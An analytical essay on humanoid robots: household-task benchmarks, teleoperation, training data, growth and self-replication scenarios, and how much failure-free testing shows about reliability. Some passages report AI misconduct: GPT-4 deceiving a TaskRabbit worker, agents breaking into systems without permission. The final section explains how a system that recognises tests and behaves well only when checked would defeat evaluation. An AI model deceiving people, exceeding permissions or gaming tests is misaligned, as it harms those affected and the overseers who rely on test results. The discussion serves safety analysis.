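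Some of the new tasks call for speed, which the first set did not. A robot must catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away, hammer in a nail until it is flush with the wood, and throw a yo-yo. Others require a partner, such as carrying a coffee table through a door with a person, or a longer sequence of steps, such as taking the rubbish from the kitchen to the kerb. Holson added the task of cleaning up a large ketchup spill without leaving residue because readers suspected that the earlier robots had been waving the sponge around more than cleaning. The hardest task may be putting on a duvet cover, for which he allows 46 minutes.

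Around the beginning of September, more than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them. Robots at the Beijing games had just struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026). Making a bed may be the closest to being solved. Figure's video *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two of its robots tidying a bedroom and making the bed together in under two minutes. This does not necessarily meet Holson's requirements, which include two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows.

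Even the long tasks in the new set take a person less than five minutes. Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's software tasks, while robots succeed about half the time on chores lasting seconds or minutes, and only after specific training. Nobody has measured robots by METR's method, so the comparison is loose, but differences in method can't explain such a wide gap.

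Limited memory is one reason robots struggle with long jobs. Physical Intelligence's latest model can keep track of up to 15 minutes of its own actions by compressing what it has seen into text. Errors also accumulate. If a robot completes each step of a job 95% of the time and cannot repair its mistakes, it will finish a 20-step job only 36% of the time. A similar calculation by Yann LeCun failed for language models because agents can go back and fix their code. Robots can also recover from some errors, such as dropping a sock, but they can't undo others, such as dropping an egg.

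### Robots at work

Robots do better in warehouses and factories, which are more orderly than homes. In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse and drop them into a chute. Each item took around 40 seconds, though Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. Galbot also had to retrain the robot for every new product, which weakens the main reason for using a general-purpose machine.

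BMW used a Figure robot in South Carolina for ten months in 2025 to position sheet-metal parts for welding. According to BMW, as summarised in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW partly adapted the factory to the robot by adding barriers and partitions.

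Success rates can be high when the job is narrow. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) claims 98% reliability on a cable-handling task for an electronics manufacturer, using a fixed two-armed machine. An operator controls its new wheeled humanoid at the start of each job. The robot typically learns to do the job alone within a month, but the operator stays on call for anything unfamiliar. Spirit AI, another robotics company, claims 90% for simple tasks in structured rooms.

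Most of the robots sold are not doing this kind of work. Entertainment, research and data collection accounted for over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in Hindustan Times. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that only a few thousand of the humanoids installed worldwide in 2025 are working, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). He thinks customers bought most of the others for entertainment. This is one businessman's estimate, but it is consistent with Counterpoint's figure.

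### Unfamiliar homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure published results from the largest recent test of robots in unfamiliar homes. Robots running its Helix 2.5 model tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes where they had not been trained, although they had practised the same kinds of task elsewhere. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials.

A second model, trained without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, scored 9%. Figure says it kept the task-specific data and the other training conditions the same, so the comparison is good evidence that training on human behaviour helps robots work in new places. But Figure designed and scored the trials itself, and no outside group has confirmed the results.

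There is much less independent evidence, and it comes mainly from journalists. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes how an MIT Technology Review reporter hired a cleaning robot from Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, without at first revealing that they were a journalist. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau blamed heat, which it said had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

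Both visits tested a robot and its human pilot together. For jobs such as making beds and folding laundry, the pilot performs the movements and the robot copies them. Tau's co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl said the robot could already vacuum and mop without help. In August, Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, had told CBS News in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that mostly humans decided where it should vacuum. Both statements can be true if the robot pushes the vacuum cleaner by itself and a person tells it where to go, but "autonomous" could then describe very different amounts of help.

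The best-known robot on sale to households is NEO, from the company 1X. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that when The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO at 1X's headquarters in October 2025, a person in a headset controlled everything the robot did. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, from the Czech site SMARTmania, describes an early press test that also relied on a human operator. NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and two minutes to fold one item of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

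That test is now a year old, and 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that NEO will do most tasks autonomously by the end of 2026, though not very well at first. SMARTmania reported in November that the first owners' robots will be able to do only basic chores alone. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that NEO probably can't do tasks longer than about 30 seconds by itself. For other jobs, an owner can book a session with a 1X employee, who sees through the robot's cameras and steers it while the software learns from the result. Lights on the robot's head change colour while the employee is in control.

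1X and Tau tell customers about the human operators. Tesla was less open in October 2024, when its Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a company event. Elon Musk promised the audience that the robots would walk among them but did not mention on stage that people were remotely controlling part of what they did. Even at the Beijing games, organisers required full autonomy in only somewhat more than 40% of events, according to Huawei, a partner of the games. Buyers and forecasters would learn more from the share of working time during which a person is in control than from a list of chores.

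### Would a better mind be enough?

Optimists think language models will supply much of what robots lack. OpenAI did not design GPT-6 Astra to control machines, but Hindustan Times reports that the model can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm and given video from the robot's point of view. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, argues that once robots can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, existing AI can chain them into complex tasks. He expects that within two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself.

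The painting shows that a general model can work out, from what it sees, how its commands move an unfamiliar arm, which is an advance over imitating hundreds of demonstrations. However, Hindustan Times does not report the success rate, the number of attempts, how much people helped set up the arm, or any comparison with a model trained for robots. Painting is also a relatively easy test, because the canvas stays still and a clumsy stroke breaks nothing. A more convincing test would count how often Astra and a vision-language-action model each fail when using the same arm to handle the same unfamiliar objects, some of them soft or fragile.

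Some robot companies already plan to divide the work the way Gajewski describes. Theophile Gervet, president of Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that companies like his should build skills lasting five to ten minutes and leave long-term planning to general-purpose AI. But people often change a plan because of something they discover while carrying it out. Someone who strips a bed and finds the mattress wet, for example, won't put on the clean sheet. A planner that is told only that the sheet is off would miss the wet mattress, but one that watches the video, as Astra did, might notice it.

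Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot, is a rough test of how much a better mind would help. People can make robots do many things that the robots' own software cannot, including serving drinks at a party. Software is therefore a large part of the problem, and a more capable model could quickly improve robots without any change to the hardware. But some robots were still bad at housework with a person in control. NEO took two minutes to fold a garment, and Tau's robots knocked things over.

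A superintelligence might do better than the pilots because it would not need to steer through a headset and could learn exactly how each motor responds. But it would still lack information that the robot's hands do not collect, such as whether a wet glass has begun to slip. Skills also do not transfer perfectly between robots. Wai-keung Fung, a robotics lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, explains in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that one robot can pass on what well-folded laundry looks like, but the next must work out how to fold it with its own joints and sensors. He says no robot can yet reliably do all the steps of laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing.

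The experts cited by CBS News expect humanoids to need at least five or ten years to do household tasks effectively and reliably, which means 2031 to 2036 at the earliest. According to Understanding AI, overcoming all the obstacles will take many years and perhaps decades. Holson's experience is a reason to doubt the later dates, since he thought home robots were 15 years away when he devised his first contest, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

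He was wrong about how soon a robot would first succeed, but dependable success could take much longer. Figure's robots failed in 44% of their trials. If the failure rate halved every year, a hypothetical pace rather than a measured trend, they would reach 99% success on the same few chores in early 2032.

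## Would a superintelligence need robots, and how fast could they spread?

Robots' slow progress on housework would hold back a superintelligence only if it needed robots. People who say it does may mean that general intelligence cannot develop without a body, or that a system without a body could do little in the world, however intelligent it was. Someone can accept either claim without accepting the other.

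### Can intelligence develop without a body?

In a 1948 report, the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote that a sure way to build a thinking machine would be to replace every part of a man with machinery. Rodney Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) quotes Turing's suggestion that the machine should roam the countryside to find things out for itself, and his warning that "the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious". Turing thought this too hard for the technology of the day and preferred to start with a brain that had no body and could play games or do mathematics. He also considered teaching it languages, but worried that language depended too much on the senses and movement.

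The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the body central to his attack on AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people handle most situations with skills that come from having bodies and needs, and that nobody could write those skills down as rules. Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a related view in the 1980s by building robots. He combined simple behaviours, such as wandering and avoiding obstacles, that linked a robot's sensors almost directly to its motors without a detailed internal map.

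Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, trace the idea through later work. In 1999 Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier argued that an animal's movement comes from its shape, weight and friction with the ground as well as from commands in its brain. In 2005 the psychologist Linda Smith proposed that human thought develops through physical interaction, as when infants learn about objects by handling them. Jiang and colleagues consider embodiment the most promising route to AGI. They also say Turing thought machine intelligence must develop through a body, but Turing called this a sure way to achieve it, which does not rule out other ways.

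Language models have since learned to use language from text, without senses or movement, which Turing thought unlikely. Brooks admits that this surprised him and most other researchers. Part of Dreyfus's argument also does not apply to these models, because a neural network learns from examples and does not need anyone to write down the rules. Given the results in programming and mathematics, it is no longer plausible that every kind of advanced intelligence requires a body.

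Defenders of embodiment can reply that these systems rely on human experience. A model can learn from text that wet glasses are slippery because people with hands have dropped them and written about it. This is a good reply, but it gives up the original claim, because it implies that a machine can do without a body as long as somebody has had one.

It also suggests that such a machine would be weak in whatever people know but have never recorded. Brooks's main example is touch. He points out that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had spent decades or longer finding ways to capture and transmit them, through telephones, cameras and writing. Nobody has developed an equivalent technology for touch, so there is no large archive for a machine to learn from.

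People rely on touch more than they realise. The palm side of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled, dropped matches and took about four times as long, even though she could still see and had feeling in the rest of her hand.

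A reader of the essay countered with the case of a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that she lives remarkably independently but lacks the dexterity that nursing or factory work demands. Her case shows that a mind can develop without touch, but that work with the hands suffers badly.

Brooks was criticising companies, including Figure and Tesla, that planned to train robots from video alone. Figure has since put touch sensors in its robots' hands, which suggests he was at least partly right. But Figure also reported that its robots did much better in unfamiliar homes after it added data on human behaviour. This suggests that recordings of people can teach a robot more than his argument implies.

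### Acting through software and other people

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence concerns intellectual performance, so a system with no body could meet it. It would also have many ways to act.

Software needs the least help from people. Automated trading programs are thought to have contributed to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within an hour. The programs had permission to trade from their owners and the exchanges, but nobody approved each order. Regulators later introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). In 2026, AI agents under test broke into real companies' systems without anyone's permission.

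AI systems without bodies have usually needed people to do physical work for them. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by message. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI, filled the shelves at its request. The shop lost money, partly because customers persuaded Claude to give them discounts.

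People can help an AI without knowing it. During tests before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model got a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. A researcher operated the website for the model. Agents can now use websites themselves, so a similar system would not need the researcher, but it would still need an account, money and a willing worker.

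Laboratories are becoming easier to use remotely too. In December 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4. It looked up how to carry out two well-known reaction types, planned the experiments and wrote the code that ran the laboratory's equipment. People moved the sample plates between instruments but made none of the decisions.

How far a superintelligence could get this way depends heavily on how persuasive it is. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is a considerable superhuman result, but it doesn't settle the prediction, because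 donors are not necessarily acting against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out, about an earlier experiment, that people often give to charity voluntarily.

Most of these examples needed somebody who could have refused, which is a real safeguard. It gets weaker when the work is split into many small, ordinary jobs, because a courier delivering one parcel has little reason to ask what it is for. A superintelligence could therefore cause serious harm without robots. It would be much less useful in a home without them, because it could tell somebody how to lift a frail parent out of bed but couldn't do the lifting.

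### One hundred thousand years of data

The shortage of training data is the most frequently cited obstacle to better robots. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that one person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train the models that handle text and images. Robots need video matched with the movements of their motors, and the largest such dataset at the time contained about one year of data.

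Wang Xiaogang, chairman of the Chinese company ACE Robotics, gave a newer figure for the whole industry of roughly 100,000 hours, or only about 11 years, in Reuters' *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026). ACE expects to collect tens of millions of hours within two years by putting lightweight sensors on production-line workers.

| | Hours | Years, counted round the clock |
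|---|---|---|
| Industry total, according to ACE | 100,000 | 11 |
| ACE's plan, if it means 20 million hours | 20 million | 2,300 |
| Text and images behind a large model, according to Goldberg | 877 million | 100,000 |

Goldberg said that robots would need 100,000 years to catch up at the existing rate. He meant this as a measure of the gap, since companies keep collecting data faster. ACE's plan would increase the industry's total data 200-fold, but it would supply only about 2% of Goldberg's amount. A sensor on a worker's hand also does not record the commands a robot's differently shaped hand would need to do the same thing. ACE has a reason to sound optimistic, because it plans to sell shares to the public.

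But robots may not need nearly as much as 100,000 years of data. An eight-year-old, who could do most of Holson's household tasks, has been awake for only about 40,000 hours, and the industry already has more than twice that many hours of data. The child has advantages, including sensitive skin, a brain shaped by evolution and the chance to choose what to try next. Still, children show that these skills can be learned from far less data than language models use. If a superintelligence found a comparable method, the gap Goldberg describes would hardly matter.

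For now, companies are working hard to get recordings. Hindustan Times reports that Asimov, a San Francisco startup, pays people to wear sensors at work and sometimes offers to cover an employee's whole salary. It also cleans homes, with the first three hours free and later visits from $10 an hour, because new homes are worth more to it than ones it has already seen. In Shanghai, AgiBot has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" with a mock convenience store where people operate robots remotely.

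Goldberg thinks the best source of data will be robots that already do useful work. A fleet of 10,000 running day and night would record 100,000 years of data in a decade, and a fleet of a million would do it in five weeks. But customers will not buy a million robots until the robots are good, which requires the data. Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs and combining machine learning with conventional engineering. Machines from Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, have collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. They drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in to help. Starting with narrow jobs is sensible, though it is unclear how much sorting packages teaches a robot about making a bed.

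### Prices, wear and a growth calculation

Robots are getting cheaper quickly. The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025. The roboticist Ludovic Righetti paid around $1 million for one of his first humanoids in the mid-2000s, and a comparable machine now costs about $50,000.

Brooks doubts that such declines can continue for long. A computer chip can do the same calculation with ever smaller parts, but a robot that lifts a heavy box needs strong motors and a solid frame. In remarks quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he guessed that physical machines might eventually become four times cheaper. Unitree's average price has already fallen by a factor of 3.6 in two years, but part of that decline probably reflects a shift in sales towards smaller robots, such as the popular 1.3-metre G1, which are less able to do an adult's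 work.

A robot's price is also a poor guide to how long it will last. Wires that bend repeatedly eventually break. The robot maker Reflex wants those in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends, which a wire bending once a second would reach after about 230 days of continuous work. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed robot fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

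The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 and expects nearly 60,000 for the whole year, almost three times the 2025 figure, according to Hindustan Times. The firm says industrial and commercial uses account for more than 70% of shipments. This seems to contradict Counterpoint's finding that over 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection, but the two firms may use different categories. For example, a robot hired to dance at a shop opening could count as either commercial or entertainment.

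If humanoid shipments tripled every year from 60,000 in 2026, they would reach 180,000 in 2027, 540,000 in 2028, 1.6 million in 2029 and 4.9 million in 2030. The 2030 shipments alone would about equal the number of industrial robots now working in the world's factories. The world's workforce is roughly 3.6 billion people, so by the end of 2030 companies would have shipped, in total, only one humanoid for every 500 workers.

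The picture changes completely by 2035, when small differences in the growth rate have had time to build up.

| Growth in shipments each year | Shipped in 2030 | Shipped in 2035 | Total, 2026–2035 | Total as a share of today's workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 304,000 | 2.3 million | 6.8 million | 0.2% |
| Doubling | 960,000 | 31 million | 61 million | 1.7% |
| Tripling | 4.9 million | 1.2 billion | 1.8 billion | 49% |

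None of these rows is a forecast. New industries that start from almost nothing often triple their sales every year for a few years, but hardly any keep doing so for a decade. At this year's average revenue of about $27,000 per robot, customers would have to buy the last row's robots for around $31 trillion in 2035, which is more than a quarter of what the world now produces in a year.

The totals also ignore breakdowns, but this makes little difference while shipments are tripling, because nearly all the robots are new. Even if every robot lasted only three years, 96% of those in the last row would still be working at the end of 2035. Repairs are a bigger problem. If one technician could look after 50 robots (an invented figure), 1.8 billion robots would need 36 million technicians, unless robots could repair one another.

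Each robot also does less work than a human worker. On Holson's household tasks, robots took four to ten times as long as a person. At that speed, a robot working 24 hours a day would do 2.4 to 6 hours of human work, even if it never failed or stopped to recharge. Better software could make every robot already sold faster overnight, which is one reason a superintelligence could matter more than the number of robots.

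### Robots that build robots

The fastest scenarios assume that robots take over their own production. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought described such an "industrial explosion" in 2025. It would resemble the intelligence explosion, except that factories and machines would multiply instead of ideas and software. In a later discussion, Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide it into phases:

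1. AI directs human workers. It would tell people what to build and how, so production could rise before good robots exist.
2. Machines reproduce without human labour. Robots would run the mines, factories and power stations needed to make more robots.
3. Machines build things atom by atom. Very small machines could copy themselves much faster than a factory can.

Davidson and Hadshar estimated that robot factories based on existing physical technology could double about once a year if AI did all the thinking. Davidson and MacAskill also consider the case for doubling every week. One million robots would grow to match the size of today's workforce in about 12 years if they doubled every year, or about 12 weeks if they doubled every week.

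Davidson and MacAskill think this kind of feedback could be stronger in industry than in software, because software improves only when somebody has a new idea, and ideas get harder to find. But a set of factories that makes everything it needs can double without new ideas, by building a copy of itself. Any improvement in design then makes the next doubling faster.

Slow construction does not necessarily prevent this. Suppose a new mine takes three years to open. Robots could still double every year if their owners opened enough mines in each three-year period to supply eight times as much metal. The owners would have to start building the mines long before they needed the metal and devote much more labour to mining. Eventually they would run short of good ore or suitable land, and Davidson and MacAskill accept natural resources as a limit.

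Present growth is not an industrial explosion, even though tripling every year means doubling every seven and a half months. People still do most of the work of making robots, and robot makers buy motors and batteries from suppliers that grew by serving drones and electric cars. A small industry can grow quickly by taking a slightly larger share of those parts. Once robots need more motors than all other products combined, motor factories have to grow as fast as robot factories.

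Alex Gajewski predicts that a robot will assemble copies of itself within two years. A robot can do that from a box of parts without being able to make the chips, magnets and bearings, so production would still depend on a supply chain of thousands of companies and their staff. Trade policy could also interrupt that supply chain. Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped about three quarters of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, and the United States has banned imports of Chinese humanoids.

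### Electric motors and hospital software

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In their view, a new method must first become a useful product, then people must start using it, and then organisations must change how they work. Each step takes time even if the method appears suddenly.

Their main historical example is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electric motors had done little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they also rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

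Humanoid robots are an attempt to avoid this delay. A machine shaped like a person is supposed to walk into an existing workplace and use the tools already there, so that nobody has to rebuild anything. If this worked, the comparison with electric motors would be much weaker. So far it has not quite worked, and BMW had to add barriers and partitions for a robot that did a single job.

Those barriers are there partly because walking robots can fall. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size one. A robot twice as tall as another of the same shape is about eight times as heavy, and its weight falls twice as far when it topples, so it lands with about 16 times the energy. Its motors may also be driving its legs hard to try to restore its balance. Brooks does not expect regulators to certify such robots for use near people until somebody finds a safer way to make them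 walk. He has a commercial interest here because he runs a company that sells wheeled robots to warehouses, but that does not affect the physics.

Safety concerns also slow the adoption of software. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-software company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but its makers discovered only after hospitals had started using it that it missed two thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This predicted sepsis very well in old records, but for a new patient it meant that the doctor had already noticed the problem.

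In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan also argues that slow adoption will slow invention, because AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing. Results in mathematics and programming count against this as a general rule, because AI improved enormously there by practising on tasks that a computer could check. The argument is more convincing for physical work and for dealing with people, where practice takes place in real homes and hospitals and mistakes can hurt people.

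Brooks goes further, saying that a technology takes "essentially a human lifetime" to reshape the world economy. In 2025 he also thought the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. His essay mentioned Holson's household tasks as examples of what robots could not do, and robots had done nearly all of them within months. This is a reason to treat his forecast about profitable use with some caution, though it does not refute it, because the robots were slow and unreliable. Wang of ACE expects a breakthrough by the end of 2027 and broad commercial use four or five years later, in 2031 or 2032.

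The case for slow adoption has another limit that matters for safety, which is that it only covers machines that people decide whether to buy, permit and rely on. A system that acts without permission does not have to wait for those decisions. Even if a hospital takes ten years to approve an AI system, that does not delay an agent that breaks into the hospital's computers. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies. Many readers accept Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but not their views on safety, as the two acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, and that position is reasonable.

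### Can thinking replace physical trial?

Both sides of this argument mostly agree that a superintelligence would think very fast, but that physical processes involving metal, concrete and patients would not speed up to match. They disagree about how much physical testing it could skip.

How much a superintelligence could speed up robot development depends on how much physical testing it could avoid. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new generation of robots takes 24 months to develop, with 18 months for design and analysis and 6 for building and testing. A superintelligence that did all the thinking instantly would cut this to 6 months, so faster thinking alone could make development at most four times as fast. If it could also skip nine out of ten tests by predicting their results, building and testing would take 18 days, and development would be 40 times as fast. Davidson and MacAskill's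 faster scenarios need something like the second case. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the first case or a slower one, because they think the remaining tests involve customers, patients and regulators.

AlphaFold is the best evidence that thinking can replace experiments. Working out the shape of one protein in a laboratory could take months or years, but for many proteins AlphaFold predicts it accurately in minutes. It learned from well over 100,000 shapes that scientists had determined by experiment over about half a century. So AlphaFold replaced a great deal of physical work, but only after people had done enough of it to supply the data. Robots that learned to sprint in simulation are a similar case, since engineers already understood the physics of legs on flat ground.

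Nobody has comparable knowledge of the contact between a robot's fingers and an object, and Goldberg says researchers regard simulating that contact accurately as a grand challenge. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph the Shanghai AI Laboratory released in October, still gives particular attention to the problem of transferring skills from simulation to real machines.

A superintelligence might learn about things like friction more efficiently by choosing better experiments. People in robotics often repeat the same demonstration hundreds of times, which is wasteful. Nvidia has already built a crude alternative called ENPIRE, software that puts physical robots through the same cycle of automatic experiments that AI agents use on computers (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 463*). Clark sees it as a preview of how a superintelligence might try to use robots to establish itself in the physical world. ENPIRE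 removes people from the cycle and lets many robots work in parallel, but each attempt still takes as long as the robot's arm needs to move.

Running more robots at once shortens some kinds of testing much more than others. A thousand robots can try a thousand grips in the time one robot takes to try one. But a week of testing cannot show whether a joint will last five years in a greasy kitchen, however many robots are used, although engineers can get an early indication by moving the joint faster than usual. Learning how a family feels about a robot after living with it for a year still takes a year. The tests that matter most for homes are therefore the hardest to shorten, and an industrial explosion could begin in mines and factories, away from the public, well before anyone had good evidence that its products were safe to live with.

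## How reliable must a machine be among people, and can that be shown before use?

A machine that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a job of 100 independent steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). To have a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, it must get each step right 99.999% of the time. Present systems fall far short of this. Figure's robots finished 56% of their household trials, and extrapolating METR's curve far beyond its data gives a leading model a 99% success rate only on tasks of a few minutes.

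This calculation, like LeCun's argument about language models, assumes that errors are never corrected. If a machine notices and corrects nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. However, it cannot undo injuries such as a burn or harm from a fall.

The calculation also assumes that errors occur at random. Suppose a robot works perfectly in 99 homes out of 100 but fails at every step in the last one, where its cameras fail to detect a glass wall. It still averages 99% per step, but it finishes 99% of its 100-step jobs, and all the failures happen in one home. Robots that share software can also fail together, so one bad update could cause the same accident in thousands of homes on the same morning.

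### One dangerous error in 10,000

Suppose, using invented figures, that a household robot performs 200 actions a day, such as lifting a cup or opening a door, and that one action in 10,000 goes wrong in a way that could hurt somebody. One robot would make a dangerous error about every 50 days, and a million robots would make 20,000 a day. If only one in a hundred of those errors injured anyone, there would still be 200 injuries a day.

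The failure rate people accept should depend partly on what the machine replaces. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that surgery is already quite prone to failure, so a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce the risk. People rarely hurt anyone when they lift a cup, so a household robot has to meet a much stricter standard per action.

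### What a clean record proves

Let p be the true chance of a dangerous error in one action. The chance of seeing no such error in n independent actions is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the number of clean actions needed to rule out an error rate of p or higher with 95% confidence:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Conversely, n trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n. The table applies this to the household robot.

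| Dangerous errors per action | Errors a day among a million robots | Clean actions needed | Time for 1,000 test robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 4 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 200 | 3 million | 15 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 2 | 300 million | 4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 every 5 days | 3 billion | 41 years |

A perfect robot would need just as long a test, because the rule depends only on the number of trials. One dangerous error during the test would increase the number of actions needed by more than half.

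In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applied the same formula to driverless cars. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. If p is set to that rate, n is 275 million miles, all driven without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

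*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the formula above, and it matters little for a calculation with 96 expected deaths.

Less serious harm is much easier to measure. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to compare injury rates. A household trial could count bruises and broken plates within weeks, but a robot that rarely breaks plates may still do something terrible once in a million actions.

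### Why aircraft engineers gave up on testing alone

Critical systems in civil aircraft are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test software that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single unit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it failed. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

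Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running another t hours without failure. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore observe a billion of them first, or start with very good reasons to trust the program.

Fixing faults as they appear isn't enough to reach the required reliability, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. In one set of test data, the average time between failures grew 3.6-fold while total testing time grew nearly 12-fold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

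### When the evidence expires

A record of running without failures applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, so testers need a long new run without failures before they can trust the repaired version. Retraining a neural network is a more drastic change than repairing a line of code, since it can alter every weight.

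If a company updated its robots every month, its 1,000 test robots could try each version for a total of 6 million actions, enough to show a dangerous error rate below one in 2 million. At that rate, a million robots could still make 100 dangerous errors a day, and the test result might not hold after the next update.

The record also applies only to the conditions of the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it meets in use. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for calculating a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. For example, if a robot completes 3 million actions without an error, but only 3,000 of them in homes with a toddler, the whole record supports an error rate below one in a million, while the record from homes with toddlers supports only a rate below one in 1,000.

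A robot's good record can even change the conditions it works under. Parents who have watched it behave well for a month may start leaving it alone with the baby, which they never did during the trial.

All these limits hold only if the machine behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI system could learn similar behaviour if its training rewarded it for behaving well when a check seemed likely.

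If such a system recognised 99% of its trials as tests, only 30,000 of 3 million error-free actions would count as evidence about ordinary use. Testers wouldn't know the percentage, so they couldn't correct for it. A more capable system would probably recognise more tests, and if it recognised all of them, testers couldn't use an error-free record to set an upper limit on its errors in use.

### Other grounds for confidence

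Simulation is one of several ways engineers can add to the evidence from testing, because it allows far more trials. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found the basic message of their earlier argument still valid, but accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then about the test itself. A billion actions in a simulator are good evidence about a kitchen only if the simulator models wet plates and children accurately. Software also has to mark the results, and if it overlooks one kind of danger, it will do so in every trial.

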